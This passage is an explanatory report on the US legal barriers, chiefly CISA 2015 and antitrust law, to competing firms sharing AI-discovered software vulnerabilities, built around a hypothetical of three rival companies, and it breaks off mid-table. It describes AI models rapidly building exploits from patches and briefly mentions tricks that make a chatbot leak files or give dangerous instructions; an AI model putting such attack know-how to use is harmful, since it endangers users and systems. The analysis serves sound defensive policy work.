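# Legal and liability barriers to sharing AI-discovered vulnerabilities between competing firms

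## What an AI-discovered vulnerability is and who needs to know about it

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that lets someone defeat its security, for example by reading files they have no right to see or taking over the machine. An AI-discovered vulnerability is a flaw that an AI model found first, whoever was running the model. In 2026 companies began finding such flaws by the thousands. Many are in code that competitors share, because most commercial software contains free, publicly developed components that rivals also use. A company that finds a flaw in one of those components learns about its competitors' products as well as its own. In the United States, antitrust law, securities law, private contracts and a 2015 statute on security information all affect whether the company may share what it learned. It is much less clear whether those rules are what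 keeps companies from sharing.

### From flaw to fix

A flaw does no damage until someone uses it, and the code that does so is called an exploit. A proof of concept is an input that triggers the flaw on demand, often by crashing the program. It shows that the flaw is real but does not give an attacker control. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. The vendor writes the patch for a commercial product. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the project's maintainers write it, and many of them are volunteers.

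After maintainers fix a component, every company that ships it must build the fix into its own product, and every customer must install the update. Security researchers call the time between the fix and its installation the patch gap. This period is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to manage the danger. The finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a progress report on the AI developer's scheme for giving selected companies its Mythos model to find and fix flaws. It gives the industry convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if one is released within those 90 days. Until then, those who know about the flaw are under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy while fixes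 are prepared.

A recent case involving PHP, the programming language under WordPress and many other websites, shows how this goes wrong. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the security firm Wiz found the first of two flaws on 19 August 2026 with the help of Google and OpenAI models, and reported to PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the reports four weeks later, on 21 September, and released patches on 21 October. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker with no account run code on the server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

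The embargo did not hold. On 20 October the flaws' public catalogue numbers began circulating online, the PHP project brought its release forward by a day, and one of the firms that had reported the flaws mistakenly published a video of its working attack. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, says that the software-security company Chainguard broke the embargo (Gooding 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). But Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches shipped and three days before the numbers surfaced, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Somebody outside the embargoed group probably knew already, through an earlier leak or by finding a flaw independently.

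It is debatable whether both PHP flaws count as AI-discovered. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one had a history going back to a 2024 security audit. PHP's developers had repeatedly started and dropped work on a fix, partly because few of them knew that part of the code well and nobody knew how to exploit the flaw.

### What AI changed

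Finding vulnerabilities has become cheap. In July 2026, Searchlight Cyber found a flaw in WordPress's core code that let a stranger run commands on a site without a password. The search took roughly ten hours and about $25 of computing on an OpenAI model, according to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026). Anthropic and its roughly 50 Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month.

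For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count. These are the figures for 2 November 2026, covering a year of searching:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
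| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The rows are not successive subsets, because only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers. Some of those will be false alarms, so the patch rate of one in eight somewhat understates the share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed. The gap between 6,009 and 1,862 matters more for sharing. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. A company in that position knows about weaknesses in code that its competitors run, while the people who could fix them are unaware.

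The severity figures are probably too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among findings scored by both Anthropic's Claude models and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes and the maintainers put 51.3% there. If the partners' count of 10,000 rests on similar ratings, it is also too high, perhaps by a lot, though the corrected number would still be very large.

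The same models have made attackers faster. WannaCry, the 2017 computer worm, struck 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models were given 18 security patches for the Firefox browser and no internet access. Mythos built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about twelve hours. It built eight more from 21 Windows patches, without source code, at about $2,000 per exploit. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, so an attack on the whole browser would take more work. Real attackers targeted the WordPress flaw an hour and a half after it was patched, according to the Regional Security Operations Center's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*.

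AI did not cause all of this acceleration. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that attackers now begin to exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and had already moved to before the patch by 2024, well before Mythos existed.

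The most relevant experiment for companies that share code involved Android phones, which run on the Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system. Linux developers publish their fixes as they make them. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) started from 152 of these fixes and used publicly available models to test which ones revealed a flaw that could be used to attack Android. This produced 17 working exploits. Each took a median of 14.3 hours of the AI agent's time and cost a median of $321. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, though that figure comes from only eight pairings of flaw and device. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins. Although the Linux developers had published the fixes, hardly anyone downstream seems to have noticed that the fixes mattered to them.

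Fixing has not sped up to match, because it still depends on human attention. The file-transfer tool rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to a comment by its maintainer that Willison quotes, and about three quarters of them had some merit. Stenberg (2026), who leads the widely used open-source project curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, though the fix itself is usually quick. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried to limit the burden by filtering thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Overload alone could keep a company from reporting what it knows,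 even without legal advice against it.

### Three kinds of sharing

Almost everything so far has been about telling the product's maker, the only party that can remove the flaw at its source. That message is narrow and has a clear purpose. Legal trouble is most likely when the maker is also a competitor, or when the finder's contract with the maker prohibited the testing.

Other companies exposed to the same flaw can, once told, prepare their own updates, switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, though they cannot fix the component for everyone. If they compete with the finder, discussion of the flaw can easily drift to which products contain the component and when each company will ship its update.

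Companies that search for vulnerabilities can pool their findings, partly to reduce duplicate reports. Stenberg receives the same flaw from several people running the same tools on the same code, and Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Commercial pools already exist. Chainguard, the company in the PHP dispute, opened one called Athena in June 2026, with members including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. According to Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, members submit unpublished findings through an encrypted portal and choose how widely to share them and how long to keep them secret. Chainguard removes the duplicates and sends patched versions to members before the public gets them. The argument for this order is that attackers can make use of a public patch within hours. The drawback, in Saini's view, is that those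 who can pay are served first on software that everyone relies on. Antitrust lawyers look harder at a pool than at a single warning because a pool is a standing agreement that may include competitors and governs who learns what and when.

### Companies A, B and C

Suppose firms A, B and C sell competing office software that includes the same open-source library. A also uses B's product in its own offices, under B's licence. A's security team uses an AI model to check the library and B's product, and the model finds one flaw in the library and another in B's own code.

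| Day | What happens | Whom A might tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model finds both flaws | Nobody yet; A's engineers check the findings |
| 5 | The engineers reproduce both | The library's maintainers, about the library flaw; B, about the flaw in B's product |
| 6–29 | The maintainers write a patch | B and C, under embargo, about the library flaw; a pool such as Athena, or Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws |
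| 30 | The maintainers release the patch | B, C and A's own customers, that the update is urgent |
| 75 | 45 days have passed since the patch | The public, with full details of the library flaw |
| 90 | B has still not fixed its product | The public, about the flaw in B's product |

Between day 6 and day 29, A faces the hard choice of whether to tell B and C. If A tells only the maintainers, it can spend those weeks preparing its own update, while B and C start on day 30, when the attackers do. At the speeds Xiao and colleagues measured, attackers may well exploit the flaw before B and C finish their updates. Staying silent does A no harm and may win it customers. But A cannot safely ship its update early, because an attacker could compare A's old and new versions and find the flaw that B and C still have.

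A also has a legitimate reason to stay quiet, because every extra company inside an embargo is another possible source of a leak, as PHP's developers found out. So when A fails to warn B and C, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is fear of the law, commercial advantage or ordinary caution.

The flaw in B's product is simpler to handle at first, because only B can fix it and C doesn't need to know unless it also uses the product. The problem arises on the ninetieth day, when the convention lets A publish the flaw even if B hasn't fixed it, which harms a competitor and may benefit A.

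### What could hold A back

Four legal concerns might make A hesitate to share. First, antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other and agree on, and a conversation about a flaw can stray into products, timing and plans. Second, confidentiality duties and contracts, including B's licence, embargo agreements and the terms on which A uses its AI model, may forbid A to share what it has found. Third, sharing can create risk for both companies, because a company that knows of a serious flaw may have to disclose it to investors or fix it for customers. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, expect regulators and customers to grow less patient with slow patching. Fourth, legal protection for sharing is limited. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies that share security information against some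 lawsuits and antitrust claims, but only on conditions and only while Congress keeps it in force. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies unsure of that protection to consult counsel about other safeguards, such as contract terms.

It is hard to establish how much these rules slow A down in practice, because each kind of evidence is incomplete. Reading a statute isn't enough, since a cautious lawyer may advise against sending a message that the statute plainly permits. Companies know their own reasons for not sharing, but one that wants more legal protection has a motive to blame the law, and few will admit in public that they kept quiet to protect an advantage. Records of sharing cover only official channels, so they miss a phone call between two engineers who trust each other. Case reports give the most detail, but they cover flaws that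 came to light. If A says nothing to B and C and no attack follows, there will be no case to report.

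## What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects

Company A's lawyers can read the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to find out how much legal protection A has if it warns B and C. Congress passed the act to remove doubt about whether companies could lawfully share security information with each other and the government, and it made participation voluntary. The act is in sections 1501 to 1510 of title 6 of the US Code, though a 2022 amendment moved several of its definitions to section 650. The most detailed official interpretation is the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). It has no force of law, so a judge could interpret the act differently.

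### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

When a firm shares information with a competitor, the act protects only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" something on a statutory list, which includes an attacker's scouting of a network, the harm an incident caused, a security vulnerability, and a method of exploiting one. The act defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control.

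An unexploited flaw fits this definition, which covers any attribute that "could" help an attacker. The two departments note that a vulnerability, unlike a cybersecurity threat, need not have any harmful effect on a system. Their examples include a software publisher sharing a flaw in its own product and a researcher sharing a way into an industrial control system. The definition doesn't depend on who found the flaw, so one found by an AI model has the same status as one found by a person.

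The Act protects false alarms less clearly. A model's report of a flaw that doesn't exist describes no attribute of the software. The Act's vulnerability item also covers "anomalous activity that appears to indicate" a flaw, but a model's mistaken reading of source code is hardly activity. Outside reviewers failed to confirm about 6% of the Anthropic findings they checked, so the problem is real for a company that forwards raw model output. It matters less to A, whose engineers reproduce both flaws before telling anyone.

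Whether the Act protects sharing exploit code depends on whether the code is "necessary" to describe or identify a vulnerability or a way of exploiting it. The statutory list covers methods of exploitation, and the departments say a company may share malware. A proof of concept that crashes the shared library shows C's engineers where the flaw is and lets them check that a patch works, so A can easily defend sending it. A finished exploit that takes over a machine is harder to justify when a crashing input and a written description would be enough.

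The model's working notes are an even harder case, because a transcript of the search may contain abandoned guesses, extracts of A's own code and descriptions of A's internal systems. In a similar case the departments discuss, a company that shares the whole hard drive of a compromised computer probably goes beyond the act, as does one that shares network logs in bulk, but a company that extracts the indicators and shares those is protected. A should therefore send only the passages that explain the flaw, with the context the reader needs to understand them.

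A proposed patch is a defensive measure, a term that covers anything applied to a system that "detects, prevents, or mitigates" a known or suspected vulnerability. The word "suspected" makes this definition broader than that of an indicator, so a detection rule for a flaw that turns out not to exist still seems to qualify. Congress excluded measures that damage or break into other people's systems, to keep companies from attacking their attackers. That exclusion doesn't apply to a patch that B installs on its own systems.

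### Whether the 2015 wording fits AI

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the act does not specifically address artificial intelligence. The act's definitions also do not explicitly cover operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment such as pipelines and dams) or edge devices such as home routers. Some observers think it is vital to expand the definitions so that companies know what they may share. According to the briefing, Congress could add new methods of attack and defence to the definitions or make the language general enough to cover future technology. Congress has not agreed that any change is needed. In autumn 2025, a House committee passed a bill that adjusted the programme, while two senators proposed extending it unchanged, according to Cybersecurity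 Dive.

The case for new definitions looks weak for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The act doesn't name operational technology, for example, yet the departments already treat information about industrial control systems as shareable and give nine examples. The word "software" also covers more than any list of AI techniques would. An amendment would mostly reassure cautious lawyers, which may be useful because official guidance doesn't bind a court.

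The wording leaves gaps elsewhere. If A wants to give B the prompts and tooling that found the library flaw, so that B can search its own code, A would have trouble calling them an indicator because they don't describe or identify any particular vulnerability. Flaws in AI systems themselves raise a different difficulty, because the act defines security controls by their role in protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. A trick that makes a chatbot leak a customer's files defeats such a control, but one that makes it give out dangerous instructions may leave the system and its data intact, so AI developers who warn each other about the second kind probably can't rely on the act.

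### Six protections

CISA 2015 contains several separate protections, and half of the main ones do not apply to a message between two companies.

| Protection | Section | Company to company | Company to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to share despite other laws | 1503(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Antitrust exemption | 1503(e) | Yes | Covers exchanges between private entities |
| Bar on lawsuits | 1505(b) | Yes | Only through approved channels |
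| Preserved legal privilege | 1504(d)(1) | No | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records laws | 1503(d)(4), 1504(d)(3) | No | Yes |
| Limits on regulators' use | 1503(d)(4), 1504(d)(5) | No | Yes |

Section 1503 of the U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a company share an indicator or defensive measure with any other non-federal entity "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This phrase overrides conflicting federal statutes, both criminal and civil. Section 1507(k) overrides conflicting state law, so a state privacy statute cannot stop a company from sharing what the act allows.

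The antitrust exemption covers private entities that exchange indicators or defensive measures. It also covers "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so it is broader than the bar on lawsuits. If A's engineers help B's engineers test a patch, the exemption should cover that help even if they share no indicators. It might also cover the search recipe.

The exemption covers an exchange only if it helps to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity *threat*, which the act defines as an action that may harm a system. A flaw nobody has attacked yet is not an action, but a warning about it should still qualify because prevention concerns attacks that haven't happened. A would be wise to state in the message which attack it hopes to prevent.

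Under section 1507(e), however, rivals cannot rely on the act to fix prices, divide markets, monopolise or organise boycotts, or to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Suppose B tells A when it will ship its update. If the update contains only the security fix, the date looks like part of the mitigation. If B is shipping the fix inside a new version with new features, A also learns B's product schedule. The act provides no test for separating mitigation information from competitive planning.

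The bar on lawsuits is the strongest protection. A court must promptly dismiss a case against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the act. When a company shares with another company, the bar applies if they meet the act's general conditions. When it shares with the government, it must also use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, which accepts reports through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a web form or email. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator already shared and for reports to the company's own federal regulator. A company that goes to the FBI first does not get the bar, even if the FBI forwards the report to Homeland Security at once, but it keeps the other protections. A can therefore get immunity more simply by warning B than by warning the FBI.

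Reporting an unpatched flaw through the approved channels may expose it to more people than a company wants. AIS distributes what it receives to all its participants, without naming the sender unless the sender agrees, so it is unsuitable for anything under embargo. Email and the web form avoid that distribution, but the act requires Homeland Security to pass indicators received through its process automatically to other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

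The other three protections apply when information goes to the government. Sharing with a federal agency does not waive attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection. Members of the public cannot obtain the information under federal or state public-records laws. Regulators cannot use it in an enforcement action against the company's lawful activities, though they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. Two minor provisions also apply only to sharing with the government. Agencies must treat the information as commercially confidential if the sender marks it so, and the usual rules on private contacts with decision-makers don't apply.

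None of these protections applies when A writes to B. If A sends B its lawyers' assessment of the flaw, A may lose privilege in that document. If B forwards A's message to the cyber agency, the government protections cover the forwarded copy but not the copy in B's files. A regulator investigating B, or a customer suing it, can request that copy in the usual ways. It would be sensible for A to send technical facts and leave out legal commentary.

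### The conditions

All of these protections depend on the sender having a cybersecurity purpose, meaning that it shares to protect a system or its data from a threat or vulnerability. In the departments' example, a researcher who names a compromised supplier to that supplier's customers so that they can check their networks has such a purpose, but a competitor who names the same supplier to sell its own product does not. The statute has no rule for mixed motives, which will be common among rivals, and the departments look instead at whether the audience can use the information to protect anything.

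Before sharing an indicator, the sender must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. Vulnerability reports contain little of this, perhaps a test user's record or a developer's email address in a code extract. The penalty is large relative to the effort of checking, since a company that knowingly leaves such information in loses the act's protections for that message. Both sender and recipient must also protect the information from unauthorised access.

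The recipient must obey lawful restrictions that the sender places on the information, which gives an embargo some statutory support. If A tells B about the library flaw on condition that B keeps it secret until day 30, and B tells a customer on day 12, B loses the act's protection for that message. But the act imposes no fine for the leak and gives A no right to sue B over it. A would need a contract to have that right. The departments treat each transmission as a separate act of sharing, so A keeps its own protection even if B breaks the condition.

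A company that fails one of the Act's conditions doesn't break the law just by doing so, but it loses the Act's protections and can share only what other laws allow. The protections don't require special wording, so an ordinary email between two engineers can qualify.

### What the act leaves untouched

Under section 1507(g), nothing in the act amends, repeals or supersedes a present or future agreement between companies, expressly including terms of service. The same clause preserves trade secrets and intellectual property rights. It considerably weakens the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", because companies remain bound by the confidentiality clauses in their contracts.

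Section 1507(g), which says the act does not supersede contracts, is hard to reconcile with section 1505(b), which bars lawsuits over sharing that meets the act's conditions. Suppose B's licence forbids users to disclose defects to outsiders, A tells C about the flaw in B's product, and B sues A for breach of contract. A can argue that section 1505(b) has no exception for contract claims. B can answer that section 1507(g) governs the whole act, including section 1505, and that making a contract unenforceable effectively supersedes it. B's argument seems stronger. A's lawyer would at least have to plan for a court accepting it, and would read the licence before relying on the statute.

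The act also protects only the warning, not the search that led to it. It authorises companies to monitor and defend their own systems, but it doesn't authorise A to probe B's product with an AI model. If the probing breached B's licence or a computer-crime statute, A is still liable for that, even if its warning on day 5 complied fully with the act.

The departments do describe a case close to this one. A security company downloads source code that criminals stole from a software vendor and published, and finds a flaw in it. The company may share a description of the flaw, even though doing so identifies the vendor and reveals the leak. The example shows that a flaw in another company's product can be an indicator. It doesn't address what happens to a trade secret claim over the code, and section 1507(g) preserves such claims.

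The act creates no duty to share information, or to warn others or act on information received. Sharing with one company gives no other company a right to the same information, so A may tell B but not C, or tell neither, without breaching CISA 2015, though other laws may still impose duties. The bar on lawsuits protects B for receiving A's warning, but if thieves steal a customer's data three months later, the act does not bar the customer from suing B for failing to fix the flaw. A report under the act also does not count towards a company's mandatory reporting.

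### Company A's messages

Applied to the running example, and assuming that A meets the conditions, the act gives these results:

| A's message | Within the act? | Where A is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5: library flaw, to the maintainers | Yes | Very little |
| Day 5: flaw in B's product, to B | Yes | B's licence, if it forbade the testing |
| Days 6–29: library flaw and draft patch, to B and C | Yes, with the antitrust exemption | Talk that strays into release plans, prices or customers |
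| Days 6–29: the same, to a pool such as Athena | Yes | The pool's terms; the operator must qualify separately when it passes the flaw on |
| Days 6–29: the same, to Gold Eagle | Yes, but the bar on lawsuits depends on the intake channel | Lawsuits, if the report arrives outside the approved channels |
| Day 30: "update now", to B, C and customers | Yes | A sales pitch attached to the warning |
| Day 75: details of the library flaw, to the public | Doubtful | Little, since the patch is out |
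| Day 90: details of B's flaw, to the public | Doubtful | B's licence and trade secrets; a claim that A meant to hurt a rival |

Maintainers count as private entities even when they are individual volunteers, because the act's definition includes any person. Foreign companies also count, but the definition excludes a "foreign power", which federal law defines to include organisations that a foreign government directs and controls. A would have to consider this exclusion if one of the library's maintainers worked for a state-run firm abroad.

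Publication fits the act poorly. Section 1503 authorises a company to share an indicator with other entities but requires it to guard the indicator against unauthorised access, which is hard to do on a public web page. The departments also think that spreading a victim's name widely is less likely to serve a cybersecurity purpose. They mean companies that have suffered an incident, which B has not, but a judge could extend the point to a rival's unpatched product. The act preserves disclosures that are otherwise lawful, so A may still publish on day 90, but it would be relying on ordinary law alone when releasing information that hurts a competitor.

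The act gives its strongest protection to the message that matters most to B and C, A's private warning during the embargo. It authorises the warning, exempts it from antitrust law and bars lawsuits over it. A lawyer would find little in the text of CISA 2015 to justify telling A to stay silent during those weeks, but could still be concerned about a contract, what B must do once warned, or whether the act will be in force next month.

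### The sunset clause

Section 1510(a) originally set the act to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since moved that date more than once. A stopgap now keeps the act in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The February 2026 renewal changed only the date (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). It applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's note *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Messages sent during the preceding gap therefore ended up protected, though their senders could not have relied on that at the time.

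Section 1510(b) keeps the act's provisions in effect after the end date for any action the act authorised before that date, and for information obtained through such an action. If A warns B while the act is in force and somebody sues over the warning two years after the act expires, the court must still dismiss the case. The antitrust exemption for that exchange also continues, as does the exemption from public-records laws for anything A sent to the government.

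It is less clear whether the protections apply if B receives the warning before the end date but passes it on afterwards. On one reading, the words about information obtained earlier mean that the information stays protected when B shares it. On the other, B's message is a new action, which no provision still in force authorises. The departments' view that every transmission is a separate act of sharing supports the second reading, which a cautious company would follow.

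The act could expire in the middle of a disclosure. Suppose A's model finds the library flaw on 1 December 2026. A can warn B and C with full protection on 7 December (day 6), but the patch does not arrive until 31 December. If Congress lets the act expire, any new detail A sends from 12 December onwards, such as a corrected patch or a wider list of affected versions, has no protection under the act unless a later renewal is again retroactive. Expiry would not make those messages unlawful, since companies shared security information before 2015 and the act did not become the only legal way to do so. But A would have to assess them under ordinary antitrust, privacy and contract law while the embargo was still running.

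## How antitrust law treats rivals who share security findings

The antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 expires with the act and doesn't cover boycotts or discussions of future competitive plans. Where the exemption doesn't apply, A is subject to ordinary antitrust law, whose main rule for dealings between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890.

### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a company that promises its stock to one buyer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints. Cross (2021) explains in *Antitrust Law*, a guide for federal judges, that a plaintiff must prove both an agreement between independent companies and an unreasonable restraint of trade. A company that acts alone doesn't violate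 section 1, and neither do companies that watch each other and end up behaving alike without agreeing to.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that argues for strong enforcement, sets out the steps in comments to the government. The plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices or lower quality. The defendant must then show that the restraint also helps competition. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. Appeals courts disagree about whether a final weighing follows, but only about 3% of rule-of-reason cases between 1977 and 2009 reached that stage.

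Courts treat some agreements as per se illegal, which means they condemn them without weighing harms against benefits. Judges reserve this treatment for agreements that experience shows will always or almost always harm competition and that have no plausible benefit for it. Price-fixing is the standard example. Agreements to limit output or divide up customers are usually per se illegal too, as are some boycotts. A small market share or the absence of harm to customers is no defense in a per se case.

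### Which exchanges of information were unlawful

In the 1950s and early 1960s, when a cardboard box maker in the south-eastern United States asked a competitor what it had last charged a particular customer, the competitor usually answered, expecting the same in return. The companies never agreed on what to charge, but in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court found that they had agreed to exchange information and held that agreement unlawful.

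Market conditions made exchanging prices harmful. The 18 companies shipped about 90% of the region's boxes, and their boxes were much alike. Buyers ordered only what they needed, so a price cut shifted sales between makers without increasing the total. A company that learned a competitor's price usually matched it. Prices were falling, and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51, but the majority concluded that the exchange had kept prices from falling further. Three justices dissented because they saw no proof of that effect. Justice Fortas sided with the majority but wrote that the exchange was not per se illegal. He relied on evidence in the record that it had affected prices, including some unusually sharp price cuts while companies had stopped exchanging prices.

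The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging prices is not per se illegal, because it can sometimes make a market more competitive. Cross adds an exception for exchanges that are merely part of a price-fixing scheme.

Section 1 also covers information other than selling prices. In the Second Circuit's *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), an employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies, with 80–90% of their industry's revenue, had used shared pay data to hold salaries down. They sent detailed figures to a consultant, which compiled them and sent them back, and their personnel staff met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. The appeals court revived the suit after a trial judge dismissed it, but decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The consultant's role as intermediary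 did not defeat the claim. Similarly, Chainguard's role as operator of the Athena pool would not protect members who used the pool to swap commercial plans.

A flaw report does not help rivals run a cartel, even though it has features that usually make courts suspicious. Cross explains that courts worry most about current or future information on identifiable companies, and less about old or averaged figures or data that the public can also see. A's report is current, names a component in B's product and has to stay secret. Courts care about these features because they help a cartel reach agreement and catch members who cheat. A crashing input for a shared library does neither, because it contains nothing about A's prices or planned sales. B can use it to make its own product safer, so A loses an advantage by sharing it.

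Sharing flaws could weaken competition in one way. Companies compete partly on security, and if A, B and C promised to share every finding immediately, none of them would gain much by searching harder. A plaintiff could make this argument because the rule of reason covers quality and innovation as well as price, but would have to prove that the companies had cut back their searching or that their products had become worse. That seems difficult when the flaw is in a library that none of them wrote.

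### From the 2000 letter to the 2026 inquiry

The closest official precedent is a business review letter from October 2000, a written statement of whether the Department of Justice intends to challenge proposed conduct. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research body, had asked whether the government would object if energy companies exchanged security information. The Department of Justice (2000) replied that it was "not presently inclined" to sue.

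The members planned to share good security practices and information about flaws in specific equipment and software they used, including test results, proposed fixes and any doubts about those fixes. The department relied on promises that any energy company could join on equal terms, that members would not discuss prices, capacity or future plans, that nobody would recommend for or against a manufacturer's products, and that each company would decide alone what to buy. On those terms, the department thought the exchange might even help competition by lowering the cost of security.

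The letter fits A's situation only in part. Most members planned to share flaws in products they bought, whereas A, B and C sell competing products. Manufacturers could join too, and most of what they reported would go to all full members, but the institute promised that the exchange would not be used for negotiations between them. The letter therefore gives A good support for telling B about a flaw, but much less for negotiating with B over what to do next.

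In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a more general statement. They had found that some companies hesitated to share security information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which supports new legislation on the subject. According to *FTC and DOJ*, a note by the law firm Cooley, the agencies called such sharing "very different" from exchanging prices, output or business plans, and reaffirmed the 2000 letter. The FTC said it wanted to reduce uncertainty.

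On 11 December 2024, the agencies then withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, also from 2000, without replacing them. The guidelines had explained how enforcers judged joint projects of all kinds. According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, the agencies withdrew them because they lagged behind the case law, relied on outdated methods and on policy statements since withdrawn, and didn't address technologies such as AI. Companies would have to read the statutes and cases instead, and the agencies would enforce the law case by case.

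The withdrawal removed general reassurance, but probably little that A could have used for a flaw report. Under the guidelines, most collaborations were presumed lawful if the participants held no more than 20% of the market, which would not help large software companies. The Justice Department had already withdrawn a separate safe harbour for information exchanges in 2023. That safe harbour was written for healthcare statistics but widely treated as a general rule, and it required the data to be more than three months old. By then, A would already be free to publish the flaw under the usual 90-day convention. The 2014 statement, which does fit flaw reports, was not withdrawn in December 2024.

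On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. ITIF wants the safe harbours back, with a wider one for information sharing. The American Antitrust Institute opposes all safe harbours because it expects powerful companies to arrange their conduct to fit within them. *The Prompt* (2026), published on 1 July by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, described the agencies as still revising the guidelines.

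The agencies apparently had not issued replacements by early December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), dated 17 November, includes antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI companies coordinating the pace of new releases. Most of those who answered opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

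It is hard to predict what the agencies will write. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, voted against the 2024 withdrawal, according to Felstead (2026), *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. But he has also questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His doubts concerned agreements to limit AI development, which pose a much harder antitrust question than a flaw report does. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* quotes a senior US official as saying that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

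### A sends B the flaw

If A emails B on day 6 and expects nothing in return, there may be no agreement. If the two security teams regularly warn each other, a court would probably find one, as it did with the box makers, even though their exchanges were casual and irregular. A's better defence is the content of the message. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would have to show that the warning harmed competition, which seems difficult even if A and B dominated the market.

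The antitrust risk comes from any commercial information A includes in the email. The component, the affected versions, the crashing input and a draft patch are technical. A remark that a large customer still runs the old version is commercial, and so is the date of A's next product release. A can reduce the risk by having engineers write the message and keeping sales staff out of the conversation.

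### A and B agree on dates

Agreements about timing restrict what A and B may do, so they need more justification than the warning itself.

| What A and B agree | What it holds back | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the flaw's details secret until day 30 | Publication | Rule of reason, with a strong defence |
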